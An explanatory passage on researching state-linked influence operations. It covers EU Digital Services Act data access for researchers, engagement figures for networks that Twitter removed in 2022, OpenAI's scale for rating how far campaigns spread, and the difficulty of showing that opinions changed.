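The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can ask for publicly accessible data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Their research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of how Chinese accounts influence American views on electricity prices might not qualify.

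Even an approved project may not get the most useful evidence. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets, and it could easily argue this about login records and detection signals. Access to public data has also been slow to improve. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

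### How many people the networks reached

A large network does not necessarily have an audience. The six networks that Twitter removed in 2022 posted 705,864 tweets, and DiResta and colleagues found that 592,333 of them, or 84%, had no likes. The total includes retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original post, so the 84% figure probably overstates how often people ignored what the accounts wrote themselves.

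The number of accounts in a network was a poor guide to how much engagement it drew. The largest network had 1,872 accounts, and its posts about elections drew little engagement. An Iran-linked network of 16 accounts produced 3% of all the tweets and collected about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet. A platform that investigated the largest networks first would have reached this one late. Much of its success came from one account, "Alicia Smith", which had 24,319 followers and joined a community of left-leaning Americans who follow each other back.

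Likes also don't measure some kinds of influence. The 10Votes network had five accounts, and no tweet from its main account got more than 612 reactions. Yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement, a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets, and its Reddit persona appeared to moderate a political forum.

Early detection may partly explain the networks' poor reach, because a network that a platform removes early has less time to find an audience. DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter's staff with stopping the networks before they achieved significant reach. Early removal can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the Iran-linked networks had been active since 2020 and posted 109,410 tweets.

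OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Iranian journalists a 4 and the Russian think tank a 5, partly because some of the Russian claims had prompted fact-checks and official denials. In Bolivia, the government denied a fake recording about an imminent water shut-off in La Paz. A denial shows that officials noticed a rumour and thought it might spread, but not how many people believed it. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

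It is harder to determine whether any of these campaigns changed opinions. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats the question as open, even now that AI can increase the quantity of propaganda and improve its quality. To answer it, researchers would need to know which real users saw the posts and how their views changed compared with the views of similar people who didn't see them. Platforms could supply the viewing records, but takedown announcements seldom include them.
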